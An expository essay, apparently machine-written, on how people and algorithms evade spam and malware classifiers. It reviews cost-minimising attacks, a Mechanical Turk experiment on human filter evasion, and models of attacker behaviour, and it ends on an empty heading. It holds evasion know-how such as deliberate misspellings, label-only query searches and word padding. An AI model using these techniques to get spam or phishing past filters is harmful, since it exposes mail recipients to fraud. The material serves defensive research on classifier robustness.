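# How people evade classifiers, compared with optimisation-based attacks

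## Evading a classifier and how attacks are modelled

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. A spam filter takes an email and labels it spam or legitimate; a malware detector does a similar job for files. Security classifiers differ from most others in that somebody wants them to make mistakes. Evasion means changing an input at the time of use so that the classifier labels it benign while it still serves the attacker's purpose. (Tampering with the data from which the classifier learns is a separate kind of attack.)

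People often try to evade classifiers by editing text by hand. They guess, misspell words, rewrite sentences and eventually give up. Researchers usually test a classifier's robustness with an optimisation-based attack instead, in which an algorithm searches for the change that best balances evasion against a penalty for making the change. Whether the algorithm is a good model of a human evader depends on what it computes and the assumptions built into it.

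As Wittel and Wu explain in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, a statistical filter first reduces an email to features, such as which words occur, and writes them as a list of numbers called the feature vector. In the simplest version, each entry is 1 if a certain word is present and 0 if it is absent, and word order is lost. The filter then computes a single number from the vector, the decision score, and compares it with a threshold. In a linear filter, the score is a weighted sum, so each word adds or subtracts a fixed amount. Naive Bayes, long the usual method for spam, is linear in this sense. A word raises the score if it was more common in past spam than in past legitimate mail, and lowers it if it was less common.

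### The cheapest change that works

Write x for the message the attacker would ideally send, x′ for an altered version, and f for the decision score, with a positive score meaning spam. A cost c(x, x′) measures what the attacker loses by sending x′ in place of x. The standard model has the attacker solve this problem:

minimise c(x, x′) over all x′ with f(x′) ≤ 0

In spam, x is the email with the best sales pitch. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) assign a separate cost to changing each word, since losing the product's name hurts the pitch more than losing most other words. In their simplest case, every change has a cost of 1. The cost is a rough proxy for validity, which is whether the changed message keeps the meaning or function the attacker needs.

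*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) brought the model into the spam literature by treating filtering as a game between a filter and an adversary. For each message, the adversary finds the camouflage with the smallest penalty and uses it only if that penalty is less than the value of delivery. In one experiment, a delivered spam was worth 20 and each added word subtracted 1. An ordinary naive Bayes filter missed 94 of 481 spam messages before any tampering and all of them afterwards.

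Later versions combine the same elements differently. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013) sets a maximum distance from x and minimises the score within it, because the defender can stop a message that only just crosses the threshold by moving the threshold slightly. *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification* (Li, Vorobeychik and Chen, 2016) minimises the sum of the score and the cost.

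A filter with four words is enough to see how this works. Let

score = −1 + 2(free) + 1.5(winner) − 1(meeting) − 0.5(regards)

where each word counts 1 if present and 0 if not. A message with "free" and "winner" scores 2.5, and the filter blocks it. These are all the ways to make one or two edits:

| Edit | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| remove "free" | 0.5 | blocked |
| remove "winner" | 1.0 | blocked |
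| add "meeting" | 1.5 | blocked |
| add "regards" | 2.0 | blocked |
| remove "free" and "winner" | −1.0 | delivered |
| remove "free", add "meeting" | −0.5 | delivered |
| remove "free", add "regards" | 0.0 | delivered |
| remove "winner", add "meeting" | 0.0 | delivered |
| remove "winner", add "regards" | 0.5 | blocked |
| add "meeting" and "regards" | 1.0 | blocked |

No single edit gets the message past the classifier. If each edit costs 1, the minimum cost is 2, which four altered messages achieve. If the spammer really is giving something away, so that dropping "free" costs 3, the only solution at cost 2 is to drop "winner" and add "meeting". A spammer who can only add words cannot evade the classifier, because adding both legitimate words still leaves the score at 1.0.

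### Greedy search, gradients and access

With thousands of words, there are too many combinations to list, so the attack has to search. Word-presence features can only be 0 or 1, which rules out small steps. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (2017) gives this as the reason for using greedy search instead of gradients. Li and colleagues describe a version that picks a feature at random, tries its possible values, keeps the one that most improves the sum of score and cost, and repeats this until the sum stops improving. If the result is still classified as malicious, the procedure returns the original message.

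On the four-word filter, with a penalty of 1 per edit, removing "free" lowers the score by 2 and removing "winner" lowers it by 1.5, so both edits are worthwhile. The reduction from adding "meeting" only equals the penalty, and the reduction from adding "regards" is smaller. The search therefore removes both spam words and stops at a score of −1.0. With a penalty of 1.75, only removing "free" is worthwhile. That would leave the message at 0.5, which is still classified as spam, so the simulated attacker sends the original.

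Gradient descent suits features that vary continuously or nearly so, such as the brightness of a pixel or how often a keyword occurs. The gradient lists how fast the score rises as each feature increases. The attack moves the point a small step in the direction opposite to the gradient, recomputes the gradient and repeats. If a step takes the point beyond the permitted distance, the algorithm moves it back to the edge. For a linear filter, the gradient is the list of weights, here (2, 1.5, −1, −0.5), and is the same at every point.

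Biggio and colleagues tested evasion on a detector of malicious PDF files that used keyword counts as features. Deleting an object from a PDF tends to break the file, so they allowed only additions. Adding 5 to 10 keywords was nearly always enough to evade a linear classifier.

These methods need different information. Computing a gradient requires white-box access, meaning that the attacker knows the classifier's parameters. Greedy search needs only the score of each candidate. Under black-box access, the attacker sees only the classifier's answers to submitted inputs, and each submission that returns a result is called a query. It matters a good deal whether the answer is a score or only a label.

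Biggio and colleagues also simulated an attacker with partial knowledge, who knew the features and the type of classifier but not its weights. This attacker had the target label 100 samples, trained a copy on them and ran gradient descent on the copy. The attack was only slightly less successful than one with full knowledge. The current US government taxonomy of such attacks, published by the national standards institute (NIST, 2025), also sorts them by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Slides by Vassilev, a co-author of the taxonomy, place grey-box attacks between white-box and black-box ones.

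### Seeing only "blocked" or "delivered"

A person who sees only the four-word filter's label can't tell how much an edit has helped. If she removes "free", the score drops from 2.5 to 0.5, most of the way to the threshold, but the filter still blocks the message. She would get the same result from adding "regards", which barely lowers the score, so she doesn't know to keep the first edit and try one more. She may well put "free" back and try a different edit.

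Lowd and Meek showed that labels alone are nevertheless enough for a systematic searcher. Their method starts from a message that the filter delivers and works back towards the ideal one. Suppose the delivered message contains "meeting" and "regards" and neither spam word, so it differs from the ideal in four places. The searcher first puts "free" back. The message scores −0.5 and is delivered, so "free" stays. Putting "winner" back raises the score to 1.0 and the message is blocked, so the searcher takes "winner" out again. Removing "meeting" gives a score of 0.5 and the message is blocked, so the searcher restores "meeting". Removing "regards" gives a score of 0.0 and the message is delivered. After four queries, the message contains "free" and "meeting" and is two edits from the ideal, the fewest possible for a delivered message.

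The full algorithm also tries to replace any two changes with a single different one. Lowd and Meek proved that, for linear filters whose features record only whether each word is present, and when all changes count equally, the result never uses more than twice the minimum number of changes.

Lowd and Meek then ran their search against filters they had trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. It never needed more than 1.5 times the minimum number of word changes, and the median was within 17 per cent of the minimum. But it needed many queries. Against naive Bayes with a 23,000-word dictionary, the median run took 23 word changes and about 261,000 queries. Even in the set-up that needed the fewest queries, with 1,000 words and a different linear filter, the median was about 9,000. These figures leave out the runs in which the search never got started, which were 16 per cent for one filter and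 28 per cent for the other. Lowd and Meek note that knowledge of the domain can greatly reduce the number of queries. A spammer might send 9,000 probes with a script and a test account, but a person won't type that many by hand.

### What the model takes for granted

Over time, models of attacks have come to assume that the attacker knows less. Dalvi and colleagues assumed the adversary knew every parameter of the filter. Lowd and Meek called this unrealistic and let the attacker query the filter instead. But their attacker still knows what the features are and can only change their values. Real spammers often attack the earlier step, where text is converted into features. Wittel and Wu describe tricks that disrupt this step, such as splitting a word with spaces or swapping letters. Writing "fr3e" removes the feature "free" but barely weakens the pitch, because the reader still understands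 the offer. A model that treats this edit as if it deleted the word makes evasion look harder than it is.

The attacker's goal is also simpler in the model than in practice. The modelled attacker has one message, one filter and one score to beat, whereas a spammer wants an attack that works repeatedly, on many filters, with little effort. Wittel and Wu padded a short spam message with common English words and tested it on two filters. With 100 added words, one filter passed 943 of 1,000 versions as legitimate, while the other caught all of them. Even a perfect attack on one filter may therefore be of little use to a spammer who needs to get past many.

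The model seems furthest from a human evader in its treatment of effort. The cost function c(x, x′) measures damage to the message but not the work of finding the edit. For a person, working out which word matters is plausibly harder than changing one more word. *Behavioral Experiments in Email Filter Evasion*, by Ke, Li and Vorobeychik, describes an experiment designed to study how people go about evasion. As for rationality, Dalvi and colleagues themselves expected that real adversaries would often act suboptimally, and left the matter to future work.

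### Worst case and likely loss

How much these gaps matter depends on what the attack model is for. It may be used to measure how badly the classifier could fail if somebody found the most damaging permitted change, or to predict likely losses, such as how much spam will get through given the people who actually send it.

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, distinguish expected risk from adversarial risk. Expected risk is the average loss over inputs as they naturally arrive. Adversarial risk is the average of the largest loss that any permitted change to each input could cause. Nobody can compute that largest loss exactly for a complicated classifier, so evaluators run a particular attack and report the loss it achieves, which is a lower bound on the adversarial risk. A weak attack can therefore make a poor classifier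 look safe even when a stronger attack would reveal a higher risk.

Gradient descent can be a weak attack because it follows the local slope. This is not a problem on a linear filter, but on other classifiers the slope may vanish or lead to a minimum that is not the lowest. In the PDF experiments by Biggio and colleagues, neural networks at first looked much more robust than the other classifiers because their scores were nearly flat far from the threshold, so the descent stalled after a few steps. When the researchers added a term that pulled the search towards typical legitimate files, far more attacks on the networks succeeded.

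Han and Rubinstein (2017), in *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, trained two classifiers on the same toy data. The classifiers differed in one smoothness setting, and both were 100 per cent accurate on test data. Gradient descent reached the first classifier's boundary from two chosen starting points. When run against the second classifier from the same points, it either moved away from the boundary or took far more steps to reach it.

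Greedy search has the same weakness. Suppose a filter ignored "meeting" and "regards" separately but subtracted 4 from the score when both appeared. An attacker who can only add words could lower the message's score from 2.5 to −1.5 by adding both, but a search that tests one word at a time would never find the pair. Li and colleagues restart their search from many random points for this reason.

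Accuracy under one attack can greatly overstate a defence's robustness. Uesato and colleagues re-tested five published defences for image classifiers. Their attacks included one that estimates the gradient by making small random changes to the image, so it does not need to compute the gradient directly. One defence's accuracy fell from 75 per cent under the earlier attack to zero. Only one of the five, a network trained on attacked images, stayed near its original figure of 47 per cent.

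Predicting losses requires an estimate of what attackers will send. Li and colleagues write the defender's risk in terms of an evasion oracle, which is any procedure that takes a classifier and a malicious input and returns what the attacker would send instead. The oracle can be a cost-minimising search, in which case the formula approximates a worst case. It can also be built from records of what people did in experiments, which makes the formula a forecast whose accuracy depends on how closely those people match future attackers.

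Saying that an attack overstates the risk can mean that it overstates the worst case or that it overstates what people will actually achieve. Suppose an algorithm with white-box access gets 90 of 100 spam messages past a filter and people get 20 through. As a measure of the worst case, 90 is too high only if the algorithm ruined the messages or used access that no attacker could have. It doesn't matter whether many people would find those edits. As a forecast of what these people will get through, 90 is four and a half times too high. But if these people get 95 through by misspelling words in ways that the algorithm was not allowed to try, 90 is too low for either purpose.

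## An experiment in which people tried to beat a spam filter

Researchers need records of people trying to evade a filter to forecast what human evaders will get past it. In 2016, Ke and colleagues collected such records by recruiting 265 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online jobs for pay, and asking them to rewrite spam and phishing emails to get them past a filter. (A phishing email tries to trick the reader into handing over passwords or other private details.) They describe it as the first human-subject study of evading a spam filter of this kind.

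### The task and the pay

Participants first took a short English test and read a tutorial. They then saw an original email and typed their own version beside it. Each task used one of 10 emails and allowed up to 20 submissions. After every submission, the participant learned whether the filter had blocked the message and, if not, its score. Each participant did at most two tasks. There were 482 tasks, which allowed a maximum of about 9,600 submissions.

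The filter was a naive Bayes classifier that checked each email for 500 words. These were the words whose frequency differed most between spam and legitimate mail in a public research collection, and the filter classified about 91 per cent of that collection correctly. It stayed the same throughout the experiment. (Li and colleagues, who later reused the submissions to test a retrained filter, call the original a support vector machine, which is a different kind of classifier.)

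A blocked message scored nothing. A delivered one scored

r = 100 × e^(−1.5c)

where c is the cost of the changes. An unchanged message that got through would score 100. The score falls to 47 at a cost of 0.5 and to 22 at a cost of 1. For each task, participants earned 1 dollar plus 4 cents for every point of their best score, so they could make between 1 and 5 dollars. A sample screen shows a score of 57, which is worth $3.28 and implies a cost of about 0.37. The cost therefore can't be a plain count of changed words, but Ke and colleagues don't say in the paper how they scaled it. They also give two accounts of which submissions counted. In the main text, the best of all 20 sets the pay, while a footnote calls the first five practice.

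These incentives are close to those in the standard attack model, since participants did best by finding the smallest change that got the message delivered. But they didn't know which words the filter checked, how much weight each word had or how the program measured the size of a change.

Ke and colleagues randomly varied whether the filter's responses were noisy and which cost function applied. In the noisy tasks, the program reversed each of the filter's decisions with a probability of 10 per cent. The strict cost function penalised participants for every filter word they added or removed. The tolerant version was meant not to penalise them for replacing a word with a synonym or with a string that differed by only one or two characters.

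*Secure Learning in Adversarial Environments*, a set of lecture slides by Li, one of the experimenters, includes an example that shows why the cost function matters. A spammer advertising a slimming product changes "weight" to "weigbt", "clearance" to "claerance" and "cheapest" to "deapest", and replaces two other words. The strict cost is 5 and the tolerant cost is 1. A reader can still follow the offer, so the strict cost overstates what the spammer has lost.

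### How often people got through

Without noise, the filter blocked 77 per cent of submissions. The share fell as people made their 20 attempts, so they were learning. With noise, the filter blocked 82 per cent and people learned more slowly, and the gap between the two groups seemed to widen with experience.

The average scores were as follows:

| Cost function | No noise | Noise |
|---|---|---|
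| Strict | 24.02 | 19.98 |
| Tolerant | 30.06 | 20.58 |
| Both | 26.87 | 20.29 |

Ke and colleagues rescaled the scores for each task so that the worst submission got 10 and the best got 100. They report that the average was over 30 per cent higher without noise, but this understates the difference because the scale starts at 10. After subtracting 10, the averages are 16.87 without noise and 10.29 with it, so the average without noise is 64 per cent higher.

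An average of 26.87 is less than a fifth of the way from the worst score to the best. Somebody usually found a much better edit than the typical participant, although in the noisy tasks a lucky reversal could also have produced the top score. A filter's owner worried about the most capable attackers would learn more from the best scores than from the averages.

An attacker with white-box access to this filter would hardly have needed to search. Naive Bayes is linear, so if every changed word counts equally, it is easy to compute how to evade the filter with the fewest changes. The attacker ranks the possible changes by how much each lowers the filter's score, then makes them in that order until the score is low enough for the message to pass on the first submission.

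Algorithms that see only "blocked" or "delivered" are a fairer comparison. Participants could have used Lowd and Meek's method of working back from a delivered message towards the original. Someone who first got through on the eighth attempt, for example, had 12 more in which to restore words and raise the score. Participants did get better at passing the filter with experience, but Ke and colleagues found little evidence that the scores of their delivered messages improved.

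The limit of 20 submissions partly explains this. If a delivered message differed from the original in 30 filter words, a single pass of Lowd and Meek's method would take 30 queries. An algorithm with the same access might not have done well either.

The tolerant cost function raised average scores by 25 per cent when there was no noise. Nobody told people which function applied, and the same edits would usually score higher under the tolerant one, so the increase doesn't mean that people changed their behaviour to suit it. With noise, the gain was only 3 per cent and not statistically significant. Ke and colleagues point out that people made fewer substitutions under noise, 47 per cent of edits compared with 52 per cent without it. That would reduce the gain, but the difference seems too small to account for nearly all of the loss.

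### What the noise did

Randomly reversing a tenth of the filter's decisions would change the block rate even if people wrote the same messages. Suppose the filter alone would block 77 per cent of them. The reversals would let through a tenth of those, leaving 69.3 per cent blocked, and would block a tenth of the other 23 per cent, adding 2.3 percentage points. The block rate should therefore have fallen to about 72 per cent, but it was 82 per cent, so people must have been submitting messages that were worse at getting past the filter.

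The same sum can be run backwards. If p is the share of messages that the filter would have blocked without any reversals, then

0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.82

and p is 0.90. Only 10 per cent of the messages written under noise would have beaten the filter itself, compared with 23 per cent in the other group. Out of every 100 noisy submissions, about 9 got through because they evaded the filter and another 9 got through by accident. Half of the successes that people saw were flukes.

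This calculation assumes that the program reversed decisions at the stated rate, regardless of the message, and that random assignment made the two groups and their emails comparable. It also assumes that both percentages describe the results participants saw, after any reversal. That is the natural reading, but another of the paper's results casts some doubt on it.

That result is a logistic regression that Ke and colleagues fitted to the noisy submissions. It estimates how several variables affect the odds of a block, meaning the probability that the filter blocks a message divided by the probability that it doesn't. Raising e to the power of a coefficient gives the number by which the odds are multiplied:

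| Variable | Coefficient | Odds of a block multiply by |
|---|---|---|
| The program reversed the previous result | 3.11 | 22 |
| Each earlier reversal | 0.38 | 1.5 |
| Each further submission | −0.39 | 0.68 |
| Share of the original email's words that the filter checks | 7.85 | 2.2 for each 10 percentage points |

The first two rows suggest that a reversal did immediate harm and that some of it lasted. A plausible reason is that most reversals made a bad message look successful. If the filter would have blocked nine messages in ten, then nine reversals in ten had this effect. The participant would naturally build on the bad message, and the filter would probably block the next version.

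These effect sizes are hard to take literally. At a block rate of 82 per cent, the odds are about 4.6, and multiplying them by 22 gives a block rate of 99 per cent. But a filter that reverses one decision in ten lets through at least a tenth of any kind of message, so participants can't see a block rate above 90 per cent. The effect in the third row is also too large, since it would divide the odds by about 1,650 over 19 further submissions, whereas the noise keeps them between 1/9 and 9.

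Perhaps the regression predicts the filter's decision before the reversal. If the 82 per cent is also from before the reversal, noise still made people's messages worse, but by 5 percentage points rather than 13.

Noise should affect a cost-minimising attacker much less. With white-box access, the attacker works out the edit without any queries, so there is no feedback for the noise to corrupt. An algorithm that relies on queries can submit each message three times and take the majority answer, which cuts the share of wrong answers from 10 per cent to 2.8 per cent but triples the number of queries. Participants had less reason to do this, because nobody had told them about the noise.

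Although the noise made the filter's rules harder to learn, an attacker who knew about it could have exploited it by sending the original email repeatedly. If the program accepted an unchanged email and drew a fresh random number for each submission, sending the original 20 times would give an 88 per cent chance that at least one copy got through. That copy would score 100 and earn the full 5 dollars. If the first five submissions were practice, the chance would be 79 per cent.

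Based on this result, Ke and colleagues recommend adding a small amount of noise to real filters, but warn that it reduces accuracy. At the level they tested, accuracy on ordinary mail would fall from 91 to about 83 per cent, and the filter would block a tenth of the legitimate messages that it now delivers. Spammers also already send the same message many times. If the filter made a fresh random choice for each copy, it would deliver about 100,000 out of a million identical spam messages that it now blocks. Noise therefore looks more useful against an evader who is still learning from a few attempts than against a mass mailing.

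### What people changed

People changed many words between consecutive submissions. They averaged nearly 48 edits without noise and 45.86 with noise, counting each added or deleted word as one edit. They rewrote the most in the first few submissions, and the amount of rewriting levelled off after the third.

Because participants made so many changes at once, they could learn little about any particular word from whether a message was blocked or delivered. The searches described earlier test one change at a time, or at most a small combination, to identify what caused the result. A cost-minimising attacker also leaves alone any word that the filter doesn't check, since changing it achieves nothing. Participants couldn't know which words the filter ignored. Changing those words carried no penalty, because the cost function counted only filter words, but participants used up attempts without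 learning much.

Synonyms made up less than 3 per cent of edits. Over 45 per cent were character substitutions, in which the new word differed from the old by one or two characters. Ke and colleagues note that some of these were probably accidental, since many short words differ by only a letter or two. Replacing "of" with "on" while rewriting a sentence, for example, would count as a character substitution. But over 22 per cent of the two-character substitutions produced strings that aren't in the dictionary, which suggests deliberate misspelling.

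Misspelling words, as in "fr3e", was a good choice against this filter. Under the tolerant cost function, the ideal attacker would use substitutions wherever they worked. The strict one assigns the same cost to a misspelling as to a deletion, so the attacker has no reason to prefer misspelling. People misspelled words without knowing which function applied, perhaps because they wanted the email to still make sense or because they had seen misspelled spam before.

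People's effort also depended on their recent results. When a submission scored higher than the one before, people spent more time on the next attempt and got a higher score on it. After two blocked submissions in a row, or two equal scores, they spent less time. Ke and colleagues had expected repeated failure to make people stop and think. They compare the result to an earlier experiment by Mason and Watts, in which people explored more when their neighbours in a network had found good solutions.

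An algorithm, by contrast, puts the same effort into each query, whatever happened on the last one. If people do tend to stop trying after repeated blocks, a filter that catches the first few attempts may put off many evaders who would eventually have succeeded. The evidence for this tendency is only suggestive, because people who were already more careful may have both scored better and spent longer on the next attempt. Since the reversals in the noisy tasks were random, comparing people whose bad message got through by luck with people whose equally bad message was blocked would show how getting through affected the next attempt. Ke and colleagues don't report this comparison.

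### How much of the email the filter checks

Some of the 10 emails were much harder to get through than others. Ke and colleagues relate this to feature density, their term for the share of words in the original email that are among the filter's 500. Emails with higher density had lower average and maximum scores and, according to the regression, a higher block rate.

The scoring rule partly explains the lower scores. If the filter checks few of an email's words, the participant can rewrite most of the text without losing points, but in a dense email, where the filter checks many of the words, almost every edit lowers the score. The rule can't explain the higher block rate, because the points lost to edits don't affect whether the filter blocks an email.

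The four-word filter from earlier suggests a reason. A message with "free" and "winner" needed at least two edits to get through. If the filter stopped checking "winner" and kept its other weights, the message would score 1.0, and either removing "free" or adding "meeting" would get it through. A person who sees only "blocked" or "delivered" can find a single edit that works by trying words one at a time, but may never find a pair that works.

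Ke and colleagues conclude from this that the common practice of dropping features that add little to a classifier's accuracy is a security risk, because it may make a spam filter easier to evade. Li gives the same warning about an attacker that minimises cost, in slides that compare several types of classifier, including naive Bayes and neural networks. Using fewer features is good when there is no adversary but leaves the classifier vulnerable when there is one. Dropping features therefore seems to help both people and the modelled attacker.

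But the experiment didn't test the practice directly. The filter had 500 words in every task, and only the emails differed. The regression includes thousands of submissions, but with 10 emails it can compare at most 10 values of density. The denser emails may also have been longer or more obviously spam. A direct test would give people the same email and vary the number of words the filter checks.

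### How far the results carry over to spammers

Ke and colleagues wanted to study spammers but couldn't recruit enough of them, so they used Mechanical Turk workers as a proxy. They cite evidence that experiments on the site often give the same results as those in a physical laboratory. That supports using these workers in place of other volunteers, but it doesn't show that the workers behave like people who evade filters for a living. A professional has seen many blocked messages, can reuse a trick that worked last week and could make far more than 5 dollars.

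Participants also had some advantages over a professional spammer. They got an immediate answer to every submission, and a score if the message was delivered. Their filter was small, never changed, and checked only which of 500 words were present. A spammer would find it harder to work out the rules of a filter that uses more evidence and learns from new mail. The 77 per cent figure could therefore overestimate or underestimate how often real attempts fail.

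The score also doesn't measure whether anybody would respond to the rewritten email, which matters a great deal to a spammer. It depends only on how many of the filter's 500 words changed, so a participant could scramble all the other words in the message and still score well. Some of the deliveries may therefore have been useless as spam. A low score doesn't always mean a bad message either, because a sensible rewording can change many of the 500 words.

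Ke and colleagues ran no algorithm on the same 10 emails under the same rules, which is the biggest gap for comparing people with algorithms. A run with white-box access would have shown the best possible score on each email. A second run, limited to 20 labelled queries, would have shown how much of the participants' shortfall from that score came from limited information and how much from the way they used it. Without these runs, the contrasts with the cost-minimising attacker come from reasoning about what it would do. The experimenters did fit a synthetic evader to the participants' submissions, but it models the same people, so it isn't an independent attacker.

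### Later experiments

Nobody seems to have repeated the spam experiment. Several studies have since looked at parts of the same question.

In *Creative Persuasion*, Rajivan and Gonzalez (2018) paid 105 participants to write phishing emails that would escape detection and persuade the recipient to respond. Another 340 participants then sorted these emails from harmless ones. The study had no filter, but it measured whether people fall for the message, which Ke and colleagues did not. An experiment with both a filter and human recipients would be closer to a spammer's actual task.

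People have had more success against classifiers that use style to identify who wrote a text. *A Survey of Relevant Text Mining Technology* (2022) describes work by Brennan and Greenstadt in which writers disguised their style by hand.

With 40 candidate authors, the classifiers' precision fell from over 80 per cent to under 10 per cent. The writers tended to use shorter sentences and simpler words. But the effect depends on the classifier. *A Survey of Relevant Text Mining Technology* also reports that a different program correctly identified who wrote five out of six disguised documents from the same collection.

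Later results were weaker too. *Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks* (2023) lists a 2012 experiment in which texts disguised by hand mostly pushed the accuracy of authorship identification below chance. In a 2014 experiment, crowd workers rewrote online reviews, and accuracy dropped substantially but stayed well above chance. A 2022 experiment that reused some of the 2012 texts also found a substantial drop, but accuracy stayed above chance in most cases. Hiding one's style is probably easier than the spam task, because the writer can change almost any word as long as the content stays the same.

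The most informative experiment on why people fall short of the cost-minimising attacker involved college applications rather than spam. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024) showed 100 people a bar chart of the exact weights that a program used to assess applications. Each person had 10 hours to divide between parts of an application, such as the résumé and the cover letter. Each of the first four hours spent on a part added 5 points to its score, each of the next four added 2.5 points, and each hour after that added 1 point.

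When two parts had similar weights, 21 of 27 people found the best way to divide the time, and 14 of 25 did when four parts had similar weights. When the weights were unequal, the numbers fell to 5 of 24 with two parts and 1 of 24 with four. In that last group, people gave the most important part about four hours too few on average, and 18 of the 24 spent time on the least important part, which should have received none.

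These people weren't evading anything and had only one attempt, but they had the information that the spam participants lacked. Even so, most of those who faced unequal weights didn't find the best answer. Telling the spam participants which words the filter checked would probably have raised their scores but not made them cost-minimising attackers.

Mistakes like these matter to whoever sets the filter's threshold. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) analyses what happens when a classifier's designer expects perfectly rational attackers but the real ones are biased. Some people give up on changes that would have been worth the effort, because they give the effort more weight than the reward. A designer who has made the classifier stricter to stop them then rejects honest applicants for no benefit. Others change more than they need to, and end up with features that the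 designer hadn't expected and had built no defence against.

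## Statistical models of how people attack

A designer who doesn't want to assume that attackers are perfectly rational needs another way to predict what they will send. Ke and colleagues fitted a statistical model to their participants' submissions, without a theory of why people made their changes. Researchers who study where to post guards at airports instead started from the theory that people tend to pick the better options but make mistakes.

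### The synthetic evader

A synthetic evader is a statistical model, fitted to records of human attempts, that predicts what a person would submit next. Ke and colleagues' model works on the filter's feature vector, which has one entry for each of the 500 words, and predicts the next vector in two steps.

The first step uses a separate classifier for each of the 500 words to predict whether the person will change that word's entry, by adding or deleting the word. These classifiers are support vector machines, which learn a boundary between two categories from labelled examples. Their inputs come from the person's last two submissions, the previous score, whether the filter blocked the earlier attempts, and the person's demographic details.

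For each word that the first step deletes, the second step uses another support vector machine to predict whether the person will replace it. This prediction affects the score only under the tolerant cost function.

To simulate a whole task, Ke and colleagues start the model from the original email, apply the changes it predicts, and repeat this to get a sequence of submissions. They score these by the same rules as the human submissions. The predictions involve no randomness, so each word gets the answer its classifier returns.

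Ke and colleagues report an average accuracy of over 97 per cent in cross-validation, which means fitting the models to part of the data and testing them on the rest. They say that this isn't enough, and that a useful model should also reproduce the results of the experiment. These are the average scores:

| Filter | Cost function | People | Synthetic evader |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | Strict | 24.02 | 28.63 |
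| No noise | Tolerant | 30.06 | 31.61 |
| Noise | Strict | 19.98 | 20.51 |
| Noise | Tolerant | 20.58 | 21.08 |

The model ranks the four conditions correctly, and its scores under noise are within 3 per cent of people's scores. But it does better than people in every condition. The largest error is 19 per cent, for the strict cost function without noise, or 33 per cent after subtracting the 10 points that even the worst submission gets.

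The model is less accurate about the differences between conditions, which a defender would want to know. Averaged over both cost functions, noise lowered people's scores by 6.58 points, but the model predicts 9.19. A defender who used the simulation to decide whether noise was worth the lost accuracy would overestimate its benefit by 40 per cent. Without noise, the tolerant cost function raised people's scores by 6.04 points, but the model predicts about half that.

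Ke and colleagues also compared the predicted and actual average scores at each of the 20 submissions and found a nearly perfect correlation and a small mean squared error. The correlation alone is weak evidence, since it would be just as high if every predicted score were a fifth too large.

### How much the accuracy figure shows

Most of the filter's 500 words don't change between one submission and the next, which makes high accuracy easy to reach. Participants made about 48 edits per submission. Even if every edit had affected a different filter word, 452 of the 500 would have stayed the same, so a rule that always predicted "no change" would have been right 90 per cent of the time. Many edits must have fallen on words that the filter didn't check. If 15 of the 48 changed a filter word, the rule would reach 97 per cent, about the same as the model. Ke and colleagues don't report this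 rule's accuracy.

If the 3 per cent error rate applies to the word predictions, about 15 of the 500 entries are wrong in each submission, and one wrong entry can decide whether an email gets through. Errors can also build up, because after the first submission the model works from its own earlier predictions. The averages still came out fairly close, probably because many of the errors cancel out, so the model is more believable as a forecast of how a group will score than of what a particular person will send.

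Another weakness is that the model predicts each word separately, while people often change words together. Suppose an email has five sentences with four filter words each, and a participant deletes one sentence at random. Each word has a 20 per cent chance of being deleted, so the best guess for every word is that it stays. The model would therefore predict that all 20 words stay, although the participant always removes four. Real participants are more predictable than this, and the inputs help the model predict their changes, but combining the best guess for each word can still produce an email that nobody would write.

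The lack of randomness also hides differences between people. Two simulated participants with the same demographic details and the same email would make the same 20 submissions, so a defender would learn little from them about the most successful participants.

The second step predicts that a person will replace "free" but not what they will write instead. Ke and colleagues assume that the substitute isn't one of the filter's 500 words. That assumption works while the filter stays the same, but a defender would probably add "fr3e" to the list. The model can't predict whether people would then write "f-ree", try something else or give up. It also doesn't produce any text, so nobody can check whether the altered emails would still convey the sales pitch.

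The biggest uncertainty is whether the model would work for other filters and other people. All the data came from one filter that never changed. If the defender changed the weights of the same 500 words, the model could still run, but it learned how people react to feedback from the old weights. If the defender changed the list of words, the model would have no classifiers for the new ones. Ke and colleagues don't say whether they kept each person's submissions together when they split the data. If they didn't, the model could have been trained on someone's seventh attempt and tested on their eighth. A stricter test would hold out whole people, whole emails and, ideally, a whole filter.

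### Quantal response

The theory-based approach starts from the rational attacker and adds mistakes. Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013), in *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games*, use a model called quantal response, in which people are less likely to make a mistake the more it would cost them. The model is still in use in security research, for example in *Beyond Best Response* (2026). If option i is worth U_i to the attacker, the probability of choosing it is

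q_i = e^(λU_i) / Σ_j e^(λU_j)

where the sum runs over all the options. The parameter λ is the rationality level. At λ = 0, people choose completely at random. As λ grows, the probability of choosing the best option approaches 1, so the cost-minimising attacker is the extreme case.

The four-word filter from earlier can serve as an example. The spammer really was giving something away, so dropping "free" cost 3 and any other edit cost 1. Suppose that delivery is worth 5. Dropping "winner" and adding "meeting" gets the message through at a cost of 2, so it is worth 3. Dropping "free" and adding "meeting" also works but costs 4, so it is worth 1. If these are the only two options and λ is 0.5, the probability of choosing the better one is

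e^1.5 / (e^1.5 + e^0.5) = 0.73

At λ = 2, it is 0.98.

The spammer has more than two options, however. Each of the four words can be present or absent, which makes 16 possible messages, including some that the filter blocks. A blocked message is worth zero minus the cost of its edits. The table shows how often the spammer would choose the best message:

| λ | Two options | All 16 messages |
|---|---|---|
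| 0 | 50% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 23% |
| 2 | 98% | 83% |

At the same rationality level λ, the modelled spammer makes much worse choices when there are more options, because each bad option takes a share of the probability. With 500 words there are 2^500 possible messages, and the spammer would almost never choose the best one unless λ were very high or the researcher first narrowed the list.

The formula also assumes that people have some idea of what each option is worth, but participants in the spam experiment had to find the good options before they could choose between them. Quantal response models errors in choosing but doesn't model this search.

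### Tests with human attackers

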